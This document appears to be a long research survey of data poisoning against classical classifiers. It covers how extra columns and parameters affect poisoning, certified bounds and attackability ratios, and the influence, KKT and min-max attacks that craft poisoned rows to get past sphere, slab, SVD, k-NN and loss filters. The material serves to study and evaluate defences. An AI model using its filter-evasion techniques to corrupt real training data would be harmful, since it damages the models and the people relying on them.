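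At ε = 3%, Sever also showed a weakness on the emails that had not appeared on the synthetic data. A few attacks raised its error to as much as 13.5%. The model at first classified some poisoned rows correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever scored them as harmless. Removing the other poison changed the model and these rows began to do damage, but Sever had already used its two rounds of filtering. With a third round, the error under these attacks fell to at most 7.4%. The theory assumes that filtering continues until a stopping condition holds, but the experiments used a fixed number of rounds. That number is worth varying when a toy test is repeated on wider data.

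The researchers also found attacks on a regression task that made most of the simpler filters worse than no filter, because those filters removed mostly clean rows, which increased the share of poisoned rows in the remaining data. A control that removes rows at random reveals this kind of failure.

Sever assumes that the clean gradients don't have large variance in any direction. Its inventors point out that real data often have large variance in a few directions and small variance in many. Poison that lies along a high-variance direction can go undetected because the clean data also vary widely there.

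### Columns that add no new dimensions

The earlier examples used independent columns, so the ambient and effective dimensions rose together. The ambient dimension can also rise alone. If a defender rotates the two-column Gaussian into a space with 1,000 columns, the clean rows still lie on a flat plane and keep their lengths. The filter's radius therefore stays at 2.45, and poison inside it still moves the mean by 0.07. The distance filter did worse in the earlier examples because the data's total variance grew, and these extra columns do not increase it.

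Real data rarely lie exactly on a plane. If the clean rows also vary in the other 998 directions, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, the radius barely changes, but a shift of 0.07 in one of those directions is seven standard deviations. Such a shift could cause large errors in a model that gives that direction a large weight. A filter should therefore measure shifts in each direction relative to the clean data's variation there, which the spectral filter does once the defender has rescaled the data.

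Ding and colleagues provide the theory for a different defence, DBSCAN, which groups points by density. The defender picks a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point, and core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster. The defence keeps the largest cluster in each class and discards the rest. This works if the clean data in each class are dense enough to form one cluster, so the main question is how many rows that takes.

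Their answer depends on the doubling dimension, a measure of effective dimension. It is the smallest number ρ such that the data inside any ball centred on a data point can be covered by 2^ρ balls of half the radius. For points spread evenly on a flat plane, ρ is about the same small number whether the table has three columns or 1,000. The formula for the required number of rows does not include the number of columns, but it does include a factor (Δ/δ)^ρ, where Δ is the width of the clean region and δ depends on how far outside it the poison lies. If Δ/δ is 10, that factor is 100 when ρ is 2 and 10 billion when ρ is 10.

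The researchers tested the effects of the number of columns and the doubling dimension separately, using points scattered over curved surfaces defined by polynomials. With 100 columns, raising the polynomial's degree from 25 to 65 sharply reduced the accuracy of most defended models. Changing the number of columns while holding the degree at 40 had less effect. These results fit the theory but are not conclusive, because the degree is only a rough indicator of doubling dimension, and a higher degree may also make the two classes harder to separate even without poison.

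DBSCAN did better than the other defences on three real datasets with 16 to 112 columns, at poisoned fractions from 4% to 10%. However, the researchers tuned the radius until the number of rows outside the largest cluster equalled the number the attacker had added, which a real defender does not know. They consider their own row requirement overly conservative because it demands that DBSCAN remove every poisoned row. The requirement also assumes that all the poison lies outside the region of the clean data. A label flip can satisfy this assumption if the classes are well separated, but not if they overlap.

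A practical comparison would add columns in two ways. One series adds columns of independent noise, which raise both the intrinsic and the ambient dimension. The other adds copies or mixtures of existing columns, which raise only the ambient dimension. If a defence fails in the first series but works in the second, a wide table with strongly related columns may be safer than its column count suggests.

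### Adding parameters

In the preprint *The poison of dimensionality*, Hoang (2024) examines how the number of parameters affects the damage from poisoning. The models are linear and logistic regression, so the number of parameters D equals the number of input features. The training data has H honest rows and P poisoned ones. Ordinary training averages the gradients of all rows at each step, so a single poisoned row with unrestricted values can make it settle on any model the attacker chooses. Hoang therefore studies two robust replacements for the average, the clipped mean (which shortens every gradient above a set length before averaging) and the geometric median.

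In many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles. At D = 16,900, a random direction typically has a component of only about 1/130 along any given line. The gradient of one honest row therefore gives little information about where the model should move. An attacker can choose gradients that all point the same way, so that each has about as much effect as √D honest ones.

The proof for the geometric median uses a related fact. Suppose each point pulls with a strength of 1 in its own direction. If P points sit at the same spot, the geometric median stays there unless the combined pull of all the other points exceeds P. The honest gradients point in different directions, so their pulls mostly cancel. Their average pull has an expected strength of at most 12/√D, and allowing for chance raises the constant to 13. So if P is at least 13H/√D, the attacker can hold the gradient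 at zero for any model he chooses. For linear regression, he can do this with ordinary-looking rows labelled with that model's predictions, which a filter that inspects only the features cannot detect.

Rearranging the condition gives D ≥ 169H²/P². A 10% budget requires 16,900 parameters, a 3% budget about 188,000, and a 1% budget 1.69 million. The theorem does not cover a linear model on 100 columns, because it starts at 1,024 parameters and the attacker would need more poisoned rows than honest ones. An analyst who added every product of up to three of those columns would have 176,851 parameters, enough to meet the condition with a 3.1% budget. But these products are strongly related to one another, and the theorem assumes isotropic features, meaning that the data look the same from every direction.

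The theorem also requires at least 6,272·D·ln D honest rows, about a billion when D is 16,900. Hoang gives a variant without this condition, but at a 10% budget it still requires around 500 million rows, and few tables are that long. The theorem shows that training would stop at the attacker's model if it got there, but does not quite prove that it would get there.

The result covers only the two aggregation rules named. Hoang leaves open whether every robust rule has the same weakness, so the result does not contradict the guarantees for spectral methods such as Sever. By the same reasoning, label flips are about √D times less harmful than attacks that control the features, so a defence that withstands label flips in two columns faces an easier test in 1,000. Hoang warns against treating label flips as the standard test.

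### Harm well below the theorem's threshold

Hoang found damage at far smaller sizes in experiments on synthetic Gaussian data with 5,000 honest rows. The experiments replaced the average gradient with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, neither of which the theorem covers. The true model gave its largest weights to the first columns. Hoang trained on only the first d columns, varied d, and averaged the results over ten random draws.

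In every case the error first fell as d grew, because the model gained useful information. It then rose, eventually past the error of an untrained model. For linear regression with the trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 did severe damage. The theorem would have required about a billion parameters for so few poisoned gradients, but the largest model here had 5,000. For logistic regression, less than 1% poison badly harmed the coordinate-wise median at d = 1,000. The logistic models also overfitted clean data, so poison caused only part of their rise in error.

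A second experiment comes closer to changing the parameters alone. Hoang used two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of items of clothing, both with 784 pixels per image. Hoang passed the pixels through a layer of random features and trained a linear classifier on the result with the trimmed mean. Varying the number of random features changed the number of parameters while the images and their columns stayed the same. The loss again fell and then rose, even when the poison was at most 1% of the honest data. This is evidence that the number of parameters matters separately from the number of columns.

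The main weakness of these experiments is that the attacker injected gradients directly into training and never had to produce data. For a linear model with unrestricted features, an attacker can find a row that produces any given gradient, but only at one setting of the parameters. The gradient from a row inserted before training changes as the model changes, while the simulated attacker could choose a new gradient at every step. Limits on the data, such as pixel values between 0 and 255, further restrict the gradients a real attacker can produce. The results are best read as a warning about what a very strong attacker might do. Repeating the random-feature experiment with actual poisoned rows would show how much of the damage remains.

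Based on the falling and rising curve, Hoang suggests training on fewer dimensions as a defence. This gives the model less information but also leaves the attacker fewer dimensions to exploit, and the best number of dimensions fell as the amount of poison increased. In the earlier table, cutting 1,000 columns to 100 likewise reduces the shift of the filtered mean from 0.95 to 0.32.

The defender has to know which columns to keep. In the synthetic experiment, the useful columns came first by design, but choosing them from poisoned data can make things worse. In the 1,000-column example, the attacked direction has a variance of 31 and every other direction has a variance near 1. Principal component analysis on the mixed data would therefore rank the attacked direction first, and a defender who kept only that direction would discard almost everything else.

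### How much poison any defence can tolerate

The results above concern particular defences, but *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for all defences. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean rows to predict a given test point accurately. Then with N training rows, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If 100 clean rows are enough and the defender has 10,000 rows, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned rows. The reasoning is that with that many poisoned rows, a sample just large enough to learn from would usually contain at least one.

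They prove the relation in a few special cases, including classes that follow Gaussian distributions with equal variance in every direction. The attacker in their setting knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and delete rows. The formula for the Gaussian case depends on how much nearer the test point is to its own class centre than to the next closest one, because an attacker who can make the other centre appear that much closer creates a tie. The formula has no term for the number of columns.

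The number of columns still matters, however, because it affects how far the test point lies from each class centre. Take two centres 3 standard deviations apart. With two columns, a typical test point lies about 1.4 from its own centre and 3.3 from the other, a gap of 1.9. With 1,000 columns, the distances are about 31.6 and 31.8, a gap of 0.14. The attacker then has to imitate a much smaller difference in distance, although the classes are as far apart as before and a model given the true centres would be just as accurate.

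If the conjecture is right, a defender can strengthen a defence by using a model that needs fewer rows to learn. Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the training rows into separate groups, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An inserted row can affect only the model whose group it joins. If each model needs fewer rows, the defender can form more groups, and the attacker must corrupt more of them. Better data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, roughly doubled the number of poisoned rows that the certificate covered on one image dataset and more than tripled it on another, at similar accuracy. Uninformative columns have the opposite effect, because they usually increase the number of rows a model needs.

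The limit applies to one test point at a time, so it describes targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that it overestimates the effect of indiscriminate attacks, because a single set of poisoned rows may be unable to affect many test points. The Gaussian example supports their argument. To flip one test point, the attacker moves a class centre towards that point. With 1,000 columns, the directions from the centre to different test points are nearly at right angles, so a shift that flips one prediction has little effect on most of the others. Adding columns can therefore make a chosen customer's prediction much easier to change while the average error hardly changes.

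## Measuring how attackable the new dataset is

Two datasets with the same number of columns can differ greatly in how much poisoning harms them, so a defended model may do well on one and badly on the other for reasons that have little to do with the defence. Suya and colleagues attacked undefended linear support vector machines with a 3% budget on pairs of handwritten digits, all with 784 pixels. The best attack added 2.4 points of error when the digits were 1 and 7, but 6.6 points when they were 4 and 9, which look more alike. A researcher should measure how much an attacker could achieve on the new data before crediting or blaming a defence. For linear models, they can do this with a bound on the worst possible attack or with three quantities that a laptop can compute from clean data almost instantly.

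### A bound on the worst attack

Steinhardt and colleagues derived the bound for models trained with a convex loss, such as the hinge loss of a support vector machine. A row's hinge loss is zero if the model classifies it correctly with a margin of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the row moves towards the boundary and past it. A misclassified row has a loss of at least 1, so the share of misclassified rows cannot exceed the average loss, and any upper limit on the average loss also limits the error.

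The attacker wants a high loss on test data, which is hard to bound directly. With enough rows and suitable regularisation, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training rows. Adding the loss on the poisoned rows that pass the filter can only increase the total. If the filter also keeps essentially all the clean rows, the defender's model is the one that minimises this total. The attacker's best result is then the minimax loss M, the highest total he can force on a defender who always picks the best model. For any fixed model θ,

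M ≤ U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean rows) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in the feasible set).

This holds because the trained model has the smallest total loss, so its total cannot exceed that of θ. Against a fixed θ, the attacker maximises the total loss by putting all his rows at the single worst point. Every θ therefore gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for the lowest.

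The Gaussian toy of 2012, with centres 3 apart and a variance of 0.6, shows what the bound measures. An oracle sphere filter that drops the outermost 30% of each class has a radius of 1.2, so the two circles of permitted points do not touch. A model can then give every permitted point a margin of 1, which makes the poison term zero and leaves a clean loss of about 0.07. No attack can push the error above about 7%, whatever its budget. If the filter drops only 5%, the radius is 1.9 and the circles overlap. The best limit is then about 13% at ε = 3% and 54% at ε = 30%, which is worse than guessing. (These figures assume unlimited clean rows, all of which the defender keeps.)

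Extra columns don't necessarily weaken the limit. The sphere's radius grows with the number of columns, by the √d argument, but the slab rule restricts only a point's position along the line between the centroids. On this Gaussian, an oracle slab filter that drops 30% keeps the two permitted regions apart however many uninformative columns the researcher adds. The limit stays at about 7% with 1,000 columns, provided there are enough rows for training loss to track test loss.

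### Computing the bound and an attack together

The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues starts from a model with all weights at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Find the feasible point with the largest loss under the current model.
2. Record U for that model.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean rows and on the point just found.

After εn rounds, the lowest recorded U is the upper bound, and the εn points found in those rounds form an attack of exactly the permitted size. Training a model on the clean rows plus these points gives a lower bound on M. The researchers prove that for a convex loss and a fixed feasible set, the gap between the two bounds shrinks with more rounds, so on a large dataset the attack is nearly the strongest possible by this measure.

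However, the measure includes the loss on the poison itself, so the bound overstates the damage to clean rows if the model fits the poison badly. Researchers should therefore report the test error under the attack as well as the bound.

### Results with true centroids

The researchers applied this to an oracle filter that combines the sphere and slab rules. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, described by features from a pretrained network. IMDB contains film reviews, with one column per distinct word.

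| Dataset | Training rows | Columns | Budget | Clean error | Error under attack | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | well above the attack |

The first two bounds, about 0.1 at a budget of 30%, mean that the largest loss on any feasible point was at most about a third. Some linear model therefore correctly classified every point that could pass the filter, as in the toy dataset whose circles do not touch, so the attacker could not add rows that would do harm.

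An attacker could do a lot of damage on IMDB, which Steinhardt and colleagues attribute to its high dimension and many irrelevant features. They did not test this by removing features, but it is consistent with the result on Dogfish, which has more than twice as many features as the digit dataset but resisted attack about as well.

The good results depend on a strict filter. In their plots of the attacks, the researchers set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. A real filter this strict would discard at least 30% of the clean rows, yet the analysis assumes that losing them does not hurt the defender. On the Gaussian toy data, discarding 5% instead of 30% was enough to ruin the bound, so a team that plans to discard 5% should compute the bound at 5%.

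### When the poison moves the filter

When the centroids are estimated from the poisoned data, the attacker can also move the filter. At ε = 30% on the digits, the attack put almost all its rows at one spot. This pulled one class's estimated centroid towards the poison, which rotated the line between the centroids and the slab with it. The slab rotated far enough to admit poison on the far side of the other class. The error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on Dogfish.

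The budget matters because the estimated centroid is an average. If the classes are equal in size and all the poison joins one of them, poison at a 30% budget makes up 37.5% of that class and moves its estimated centroid 37.5% of the way to the poison. At a 5% budget, the centroid moves only 9% of the way.

At budgets up to 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the digits dataset. The worst training loss was 0.12, which limits the error to about 12%. This guarantee is weaker than the oracle's 7%, which held at six times the budget. It is also less rigorous, because the feasible set now changes with the poison and the proof that the bounds meet no longer applies. For each model, they showed that the worst poison needs at most four locations, but they had to randomly sample ways of dividing the poisoned rows among those locations.

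### Separability, spread and the attacker's room

The bound requires an optimisation for every filter and budget. Suya and colleagues propose three simpler quantities that indicate why one dataset is easier to poison than another. To compute them, the researcher trains a linear model on clean data and uses its weight vector w to give each row x a single score, w·x.

- Projected separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes: Sep = |mean of w·x in class +1 − mean of w·x in class −1|.
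- Projected standard deviation is the spread of scores within the classes: SD = √(p₊V₊ + p₋V₋), where p is a class's share of the rows and V is the variance of its scores.
- Projected constraint size is the range of scores open to the attacker: Size = highest w·x − lowest w·x over all points he may insert.

Doubling w doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so only the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size are comparable between datasets. High values of both suggest that the data are hard to poison. The ratios relate directly to the bound because Suya and colleagues evaluate U at the clean model and use Size to limit the loss on the worst poisoned point. Well-separated, compact classes make the clean loss small, and a small Size limits the poison term.

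For Gaussian data with one column, they work out the optimal attack exactly. The two classes are equally common, with centres γ₁ < γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The attacker can place poisoned points anywhere from −u to u. The model's weight can only be +1 or −1, so training chooses the weight's sign and a threshold. The optimal attack needs poisoned points at only two positions, −u labelled positive and u labelled negative.

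If the poison is strong enough, the weight changes sign and the model predicts the wrong class for most rows. Its error then equals its accuracy before poisoning, Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Otherwise the threshold moves by some distance s, and the error is ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s)/2σ).

On the horizontal axis of the 2012 toy dataset (centres at −1.5 and 1.5, u = 4), a 3% budget moves the threshold by 0.07 and raises the error only from 2.6% to 2.7%. Reversing the sign would raise the error to 97%, but the attacker would need a budget of about 48%, or a u of about 78 at a 3% budget.

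The sudden jump comes from restricting the weight to two values. When Suya and colleagues let the weight vary in experiments on synthetic data, the damage grew gradually with u once u was large enough. Extreme poisoned points made training shrink the weight, which brought the clean classes' scores closer together, so a small shift of the threshold misclassified more rows. The damage was greater on data with a low ratio of separation to spread.

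### The comparison across datasets

The table gives the damage to an undefended linear support vector machine at ε = 3% from the best of the attacks Suya and colleagues tried. They computed the two ratios on test rows that the clean model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
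| Adult (census table) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (emails) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the datasets that resisted poisoning and very low for Enron. Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly by comparison. When the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails nearest the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points.

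The digit pairs and IMDB are evidence against dimension explaining the damage, although this table alone might suggest that it does, because the number of columns rises from the digits to Dogfish to Enron. IMDB has about 17 times as many columns as Enron, but attacks that had to pass filters added 19.1 points on IMDB, a result Suya and colleagues take from earlier work, and 25.6 points on Enron. The filters may not have been identical, but if dimension explained the damage, the attacks should have added far more points on IMDB than on Enron.

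Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if it adds more error than the budget, and conclude that none was effective on Adult. But the 3.2 points added are slightly above the 3% budget, although the figure for logistic regression was 2.5. The ratios for Adult also depend heavily on which rows are included. Using all test rows instead of only the correctly classified ones lowers Sep/SD from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, and Sep/Size from 0.33 to 0.18. The researchers found that the ratios on all rows track the final error, while those on correctly classified rows track the increase in error, so it is best to report both for tables with a high clean error. Adult is "robust" only in the sense that poisoning slightly worsened a poor model, which misclassified about a quarter of the records after the attack.

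Low damage in the table also doesn't prove that a dataset is safe. An upper bound like that of Steinhardt and colleagues, computed without a filter, allowed an error of up to 20.1% on the digits 1 and 7, where the best attack tested reached 3.6%. On Dogfish, the bound was 34.9% and the best attack tested reached 8.7%. The error from the best possible attack lies between these figures, and Suya and colleagues suspect that it is well below the bounds. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best possible attack never does less harm with a larger budget. Several attacks on Enron did less harm when their budget grew, so they were not optimal.

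### Why Dogfish looks safe in one study and vulnerable in another

Steinhardt and colleagues kept the Dogfish error at or below 4% with 30% poison, while Suya and colleagues raised it to nearly 9% with only 3%. The main difference is that the later study used no filter for that result. When Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab rules, the attack raised the error by 4.3 points to 5.5%, about half the increase without a filter.

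That is still above 4%, and several differences could explain the remaining gap. The earlier filter used the true centroids, and its thresholds may have been stricter. The later attackers also fitted their poison to the test rows, which inflated the damage on Dogfish, while Steinhardt and colleagues optimised against the training loss. Their result of 22% with estimated centroids shows that the safety of Dogfish came from the oracle filter at least as much as from the data.

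The filtered results also show why both ratios matter. With the filter, Sep/Size rose to almost the same value on Dogfish (0.12) and Enron (0.11), but poisoning still added 25.6 points on Enron, about six times as much as on Dogfish. The filter restricted the poisoned data the attacker could use, but it left Sep/SD at 1.18 on Enron and 5.14 on Dogfish.

### Comparing the toy with the new data

To compare the datasets fairly, the researcher trains the same kind of linear model on clean versions of both, uses the same rule to choose the regularisation, and computes the ratios on held-out rows. The researcher should also define the points available to the attacker in the same way for both datasets, for example by allowing every value between the lowest and highest in each column. These points form a box, for which Size is the sum over columns of the absolute weight times the column's range.

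The example below starts from the Gaussian toy data, and the attacker can use values from −4 to 4 in every column. Each column has a variance of 0.6 within each class, and the class centres are always 3 apart.

| Data | Sep | SD | Size | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 columns, weights 1 and 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 8 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 2.6% |
| 100 columns, one informative, other weights 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 8 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 2.6% |
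| 100 columns, one informative, other weights 0.05 | 3 | 0.87 | 47.6 | 3.5 | 0.06 | 4.1% |
| 100 columns, all equally informative, weights 0.1 | 3 | 0.77 | 80 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 2.6% |

A model that gives zero weight to the 98 extra columns is no more exposed to attack than one trained on the toy data. If it gives each uninformative column a weight of 0.05, as a model trained on few examples easily might, the attacker's range grows almost sixfold while the clean error rises by only 1.5 points. This is a small example of the irrelevant-feature explanation for IMDB. In the last row, every column is useful and the clean error is the same as on the toy data, but the attacker's range is ten times as large.

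The comparison should also include the defence. An oracle sphere filter that drops 5% of each class reduces Size from 8 to 6.8 in the toy data and from 80 to about 20 in the wide table in the last row. Although the filter reduces Size far more in the wide table, that table is still more exposed afterwards, with a Sep/Size of 0.15 compared with 0.44 for the toy data.

A researcher can use these numbers to build a fairer toy dataset. Letting the attacker range from −40 to 40 in the two-column data gives a Size of 80 and reproduces the ratios of the last row. If an undefended model then suffers similar damage on the adjusted toy and on the wide table, the attacker's range is enough to explain the difference from the original toy. If the damage still differs, another factor contributes, such as the number of rows per column. When Suya and colleagues let poisoned pixels on the digits 1 and 7 go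 up to 5 instead of 1, Sep/Size fell to 0.05, the value for Dogfish, and the added error was 7.8 points, compared with 7.9 on Dogfish. This is some evidence that matching can work, although a single pair may agree by chance.

For tables with categories, Size needs to be computed over valid rows only. Analysts often turn a postcode into hundreds of columns, and exactly one of them is 1 in any valid row. A box limits each column separately, so it lets the attacker set them all to 1 at once. With 500 such columns and weights of +0.1 or −0.1, the columns add 50 to Size under the box but only 0.2 when rows must be valid.

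### Limits of these measures

The three quantities are correlated with damage, but Suya and colleagues do not claim to have shown that they cause it. The quantities also do not predict how many points an attack will add. They depend on the features as well as the raw data. When the researchers trained linear models to separate images of trucks and ships, features from better pretrained networks raised both ratios and reduced the damage.

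The ratios can fail when used to compare different kinds of model. Suya and colleagues extended them to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear model. With similar small networks, the ratios correctly indicated that CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was easier to poison than the full set of ten digits. With a deeper network for CIFAR-10, both ratios indicated that the photographs were harder to poison, but the attack added more error there (13.7 points) than on the digits with the small network (9.6). A decision tree has no weight vector, so a linear model's ratios are little help in predicting how a random forest would fare on the same table.

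The bound requires a convex loss, which excludes neural networks, and clean data, which a defender under attack may not have. Steinhardt and colleagues intend it for assessing a defence at the design stage.

Recent work tries to replace the approximations with exact answers. For undefended logistic regression, Costa and colleagues bound the loss on the clean rows alone, without adding the loss on the poison. On eight datasets, their reformulation gave much tighter limits on the damage than a standard one in the same computing time, but proving that an attack was the worst possible remained difficult. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes the poisoned rows, every training step and the final test in one optimisation problem, whose solution gives both the worst attack and an exact certificate. They achieved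 this only for small linear models, and each certificate covers a single starting point and order of the training rows. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) describes a more scalable method that tracks the range of values each parameter could take during training, but Sosnin and colleagues note that such ranges can become too wide to be useful.

Both the bound and the ratios concern indiscriminate attacks, and a dataset's average can hide large differences between individual rows. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, each tried eight times with a 1% budget. The average success rate was 79%, but about 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

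Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure how attackable a dataset is for linear classifiers, one row at a time, in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. For each row, they look for the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives that row the label the attacker wants. Finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. They therefore compute lower and upper limits. For the lower limit, they split the training rows into small groups, solve each group exactly and add up the answers. In one set of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to get a 0 classified as a 4.

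This measure can mislead on tables where the classes overlap. No linear classifier fits every row of such a table, so the count includes labels that would have to change even without an attack. An attack on a chosen customer may then seem to require thousands of flipped labels when a few near the boundary would be enough.

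## Attacking the defence again in the new setting

Steinhardt and colleagues raised the error on the digits 1 and 7 by 39 percentage points with a budget of 30%, despite a filter combining the sphere and slab rules. Koh and colleagues tried a different attack on the same images with the same budget, and the error rose by only 7.5 points. A simpler version of their attack, which ignored how the poison shifts the filter, added 1.1 points. The two teams' filters may not have matched exactly, but Koh and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the attack, suggesting that its step sizes or starting points were poor, or that its search method is weak at large budgets. A researcher who ran only the weakest of these attacks would have concluded that the filter works.

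A researcher who moves a test from toy data to real data has to rebuild the attack, because a poisoned point from a two-column dataset has no meaning in a table with 1,000 columns. The rebuilt attack may be weaker for reasons unrelated to the defence. If it does little harm, the researcher cannot tell from the error rate alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

### An optimisation inside an optimisation

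The attacker wants the poisoned rows that do the most damage after the defender has filtered the data and trained a model:

- Outer problem: choose εn poisoned rows to maximise the test loss of the model θ.
- Inner problem: θ is the model with the lowest training loss on the clean and poisoned rows that pass the filter.

The attacker controls the rows but wants to raise test loss, which the rows affect only through the trained model. To find out exactly how a candidate row would change that loss, he has to train a model with the row included. With one poisoned point in two dimensions, he can retrain for every position on a grid and pick the one that raises test loss most.

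With more columns, the attacker has to approximate. The usual method starts from a row, estimates which small change would raise the test loss fastest, makes that change and repeats. The estimate combines how the test loss responds to the model's parameters with how the parameters respond to the poisoned row. Calculating the second part involves the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. The Hessian has about 26 million entries for the Enron emails, which have 5,116 columns, and about 8 billion for the IMDB film reviews, which have 89,527. Koh and colleagues used a shortcut that avoids building the matrix, but their version of this attack was still too slow to run on IMDB.

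The search can also get stuck. If a support vector machine already classifies a poisoned row correctly with a margin above 1, the row's hinge loss is zero and moving it slightly changes nothing. The search then stops, even if a position further away would do great harm. Koh and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with a smooth approximation to reduce this problem. In other cases, the search can stop at a local maximum of the error and miss a higher one elsewhere. On two-dimensional toy data, a map of the error shows the other maxima, but with hundreds of columns the attacker can only restart from different rows and compare the results.

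Whole-number data bring another difficulty, because rounding a row can push it outside a distance filter. Suppose the search proposes an email with the value 0.01 in each of 5,000 word-count columns, which gives the row a length of about 0.7. The attacker has to round each value to 0 or 1. If he rounds up with a probability of 1%, about 50 words appear and the row's length becomes about 7. Koh and colleagues therefore constrained the length the row would have after rounding, which added a few points of error on Enron.

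A toy plot can even give good grounds for rejecting an attack that works on high-dimensional data. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) introduced Beta Poisoning, which avoids the inner problem. The attacker mixes several genuine rows of one class to make a new row where that class is densest, then gives it the other class's label. On a plot of two Gaussian classes, this position is far from the one that does the most damage. Yet on pairs of handwritten digits, with 784 columns, the method did about as much harm as a gradient attack that tackles the full problem, and sometimes more. One possible reason is that a grid search can find the true optimum in two columns, while a gradient search in 784 columns falls well short of it.

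### Label flips get relatively weaker

Label flips are the easiest attack to carry over, because any labelled dataset allows them. Hoang estimates that they are about √D times less harmful than poison with chosen features, where D is the number of model parameters, but this is an intuition and not part of his theorem. A linear model has one parameter per column, so the estimated factor is about 1.4 with two columns and 72 with Enron's 5,116.

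The measured gap on Enron is smaller but still large. Koh and colleagues let an attacker pick emails from the test set, flip their labels and add them to the training data at a 3% budget. This raised the error by 2 points against the L2 filter alone. Their attacks with chosen features raised it by 15 to 20 points against stronger defences. Real word counts and filters restrict the features an attacker can choose, which may be why the gap is closer to a factor of 10 than 72. Müller and colleagues' results on their toy data and on the digits fit the same trend.

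### Five filters and three attacks

Koh and colleagues tried to beat all five filters described earlier (L2, slab, loss, SVD and k-NN) with one set of poisoned rows, since a real attacker may not know which filter the defender uses. They noticed that the filters fall into two groups with different weaknesses.

A small group of similar rows can change how the k-NN, SVD and loss filters score those rows. As noted earlier, a tight clump of poison gets past the k-NN filter. It can also pull one of the main directions of the data towards itself, so that the SVD filter no longer treats it as an outlier. The loss filter scores each row with a model trained on both clean and poisoned data, and that model is more likely to fit 50 identical rows than one stray row.

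Clumping does not work against the L2 and slab filters, which depend on the class centroids. But a 3% budget moves the centroids very little, so the attacker can estimate in advance which region these filters will accept and search only inside it. Updating the region during the search added just a few points on Enron.

Koh and colleagues prove that, for a linear support vector machine or logistic regression with two classes, an attacker who clumps his rows can produce any model that he could produce by spreading them out. He needs only copies of two distinct rows, one per class. The proof assumes that the filter's region is fixed and convex, meaning that the average of any two permitted rows is also permitted. In these models, each row shifts the parameters along its own direction, so a single weighted average of the rows in a class can replace them all. With ten classes, the attacker may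 need 90 distinct rows. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

The proof's convexity condition is easy to overlook when moving to tabular data. The average of two records with different postcodes is not a valid record, so the proof does not cover columns like postcode.

The researchers used these ideas to build three attacks. The influence attack is the gradient search described above, restricted to the permitted region and to two clumps. In the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, the attacker first picks a bad model for the defender to learn, for example by training on clean data plus mislabelled test rows. He then looks for poisoned rows whose pull on that model exactly balances the pull of the clean rows, so that training would produce that model. The search takes no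 retraining, so he can try many bad models. The researchers generated 99 bad models for Enron and attacked with the 48 most promising.

The min-max attack extends the one Steinhardt and colleagues used to compute their bound. Their attack repeatedly adds the permitted row that the current model fits worst. When the poisoning budget is small, the defender's model may leave these rows misclassified, in which case they do little harm and their high loss makes them easy to filter. The min-max attack adds only rows that a chosen bad model fits well, so each row pulls the defender's model towards the bad one.

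| Attack at ε = 3% | Error on Enron (3% clean) | Error on IMDB (12% clean) | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

These errors are for whichever filter held up best against each attack. The attacks would have been just as effective without the k-NN and SVD filters in the comparison. The L2 filter was essential because it limits how far away the poison can lie. The researchers ran each filter separately, so the table does not show how a combination would perform, although they designed the poison to pass several at once.

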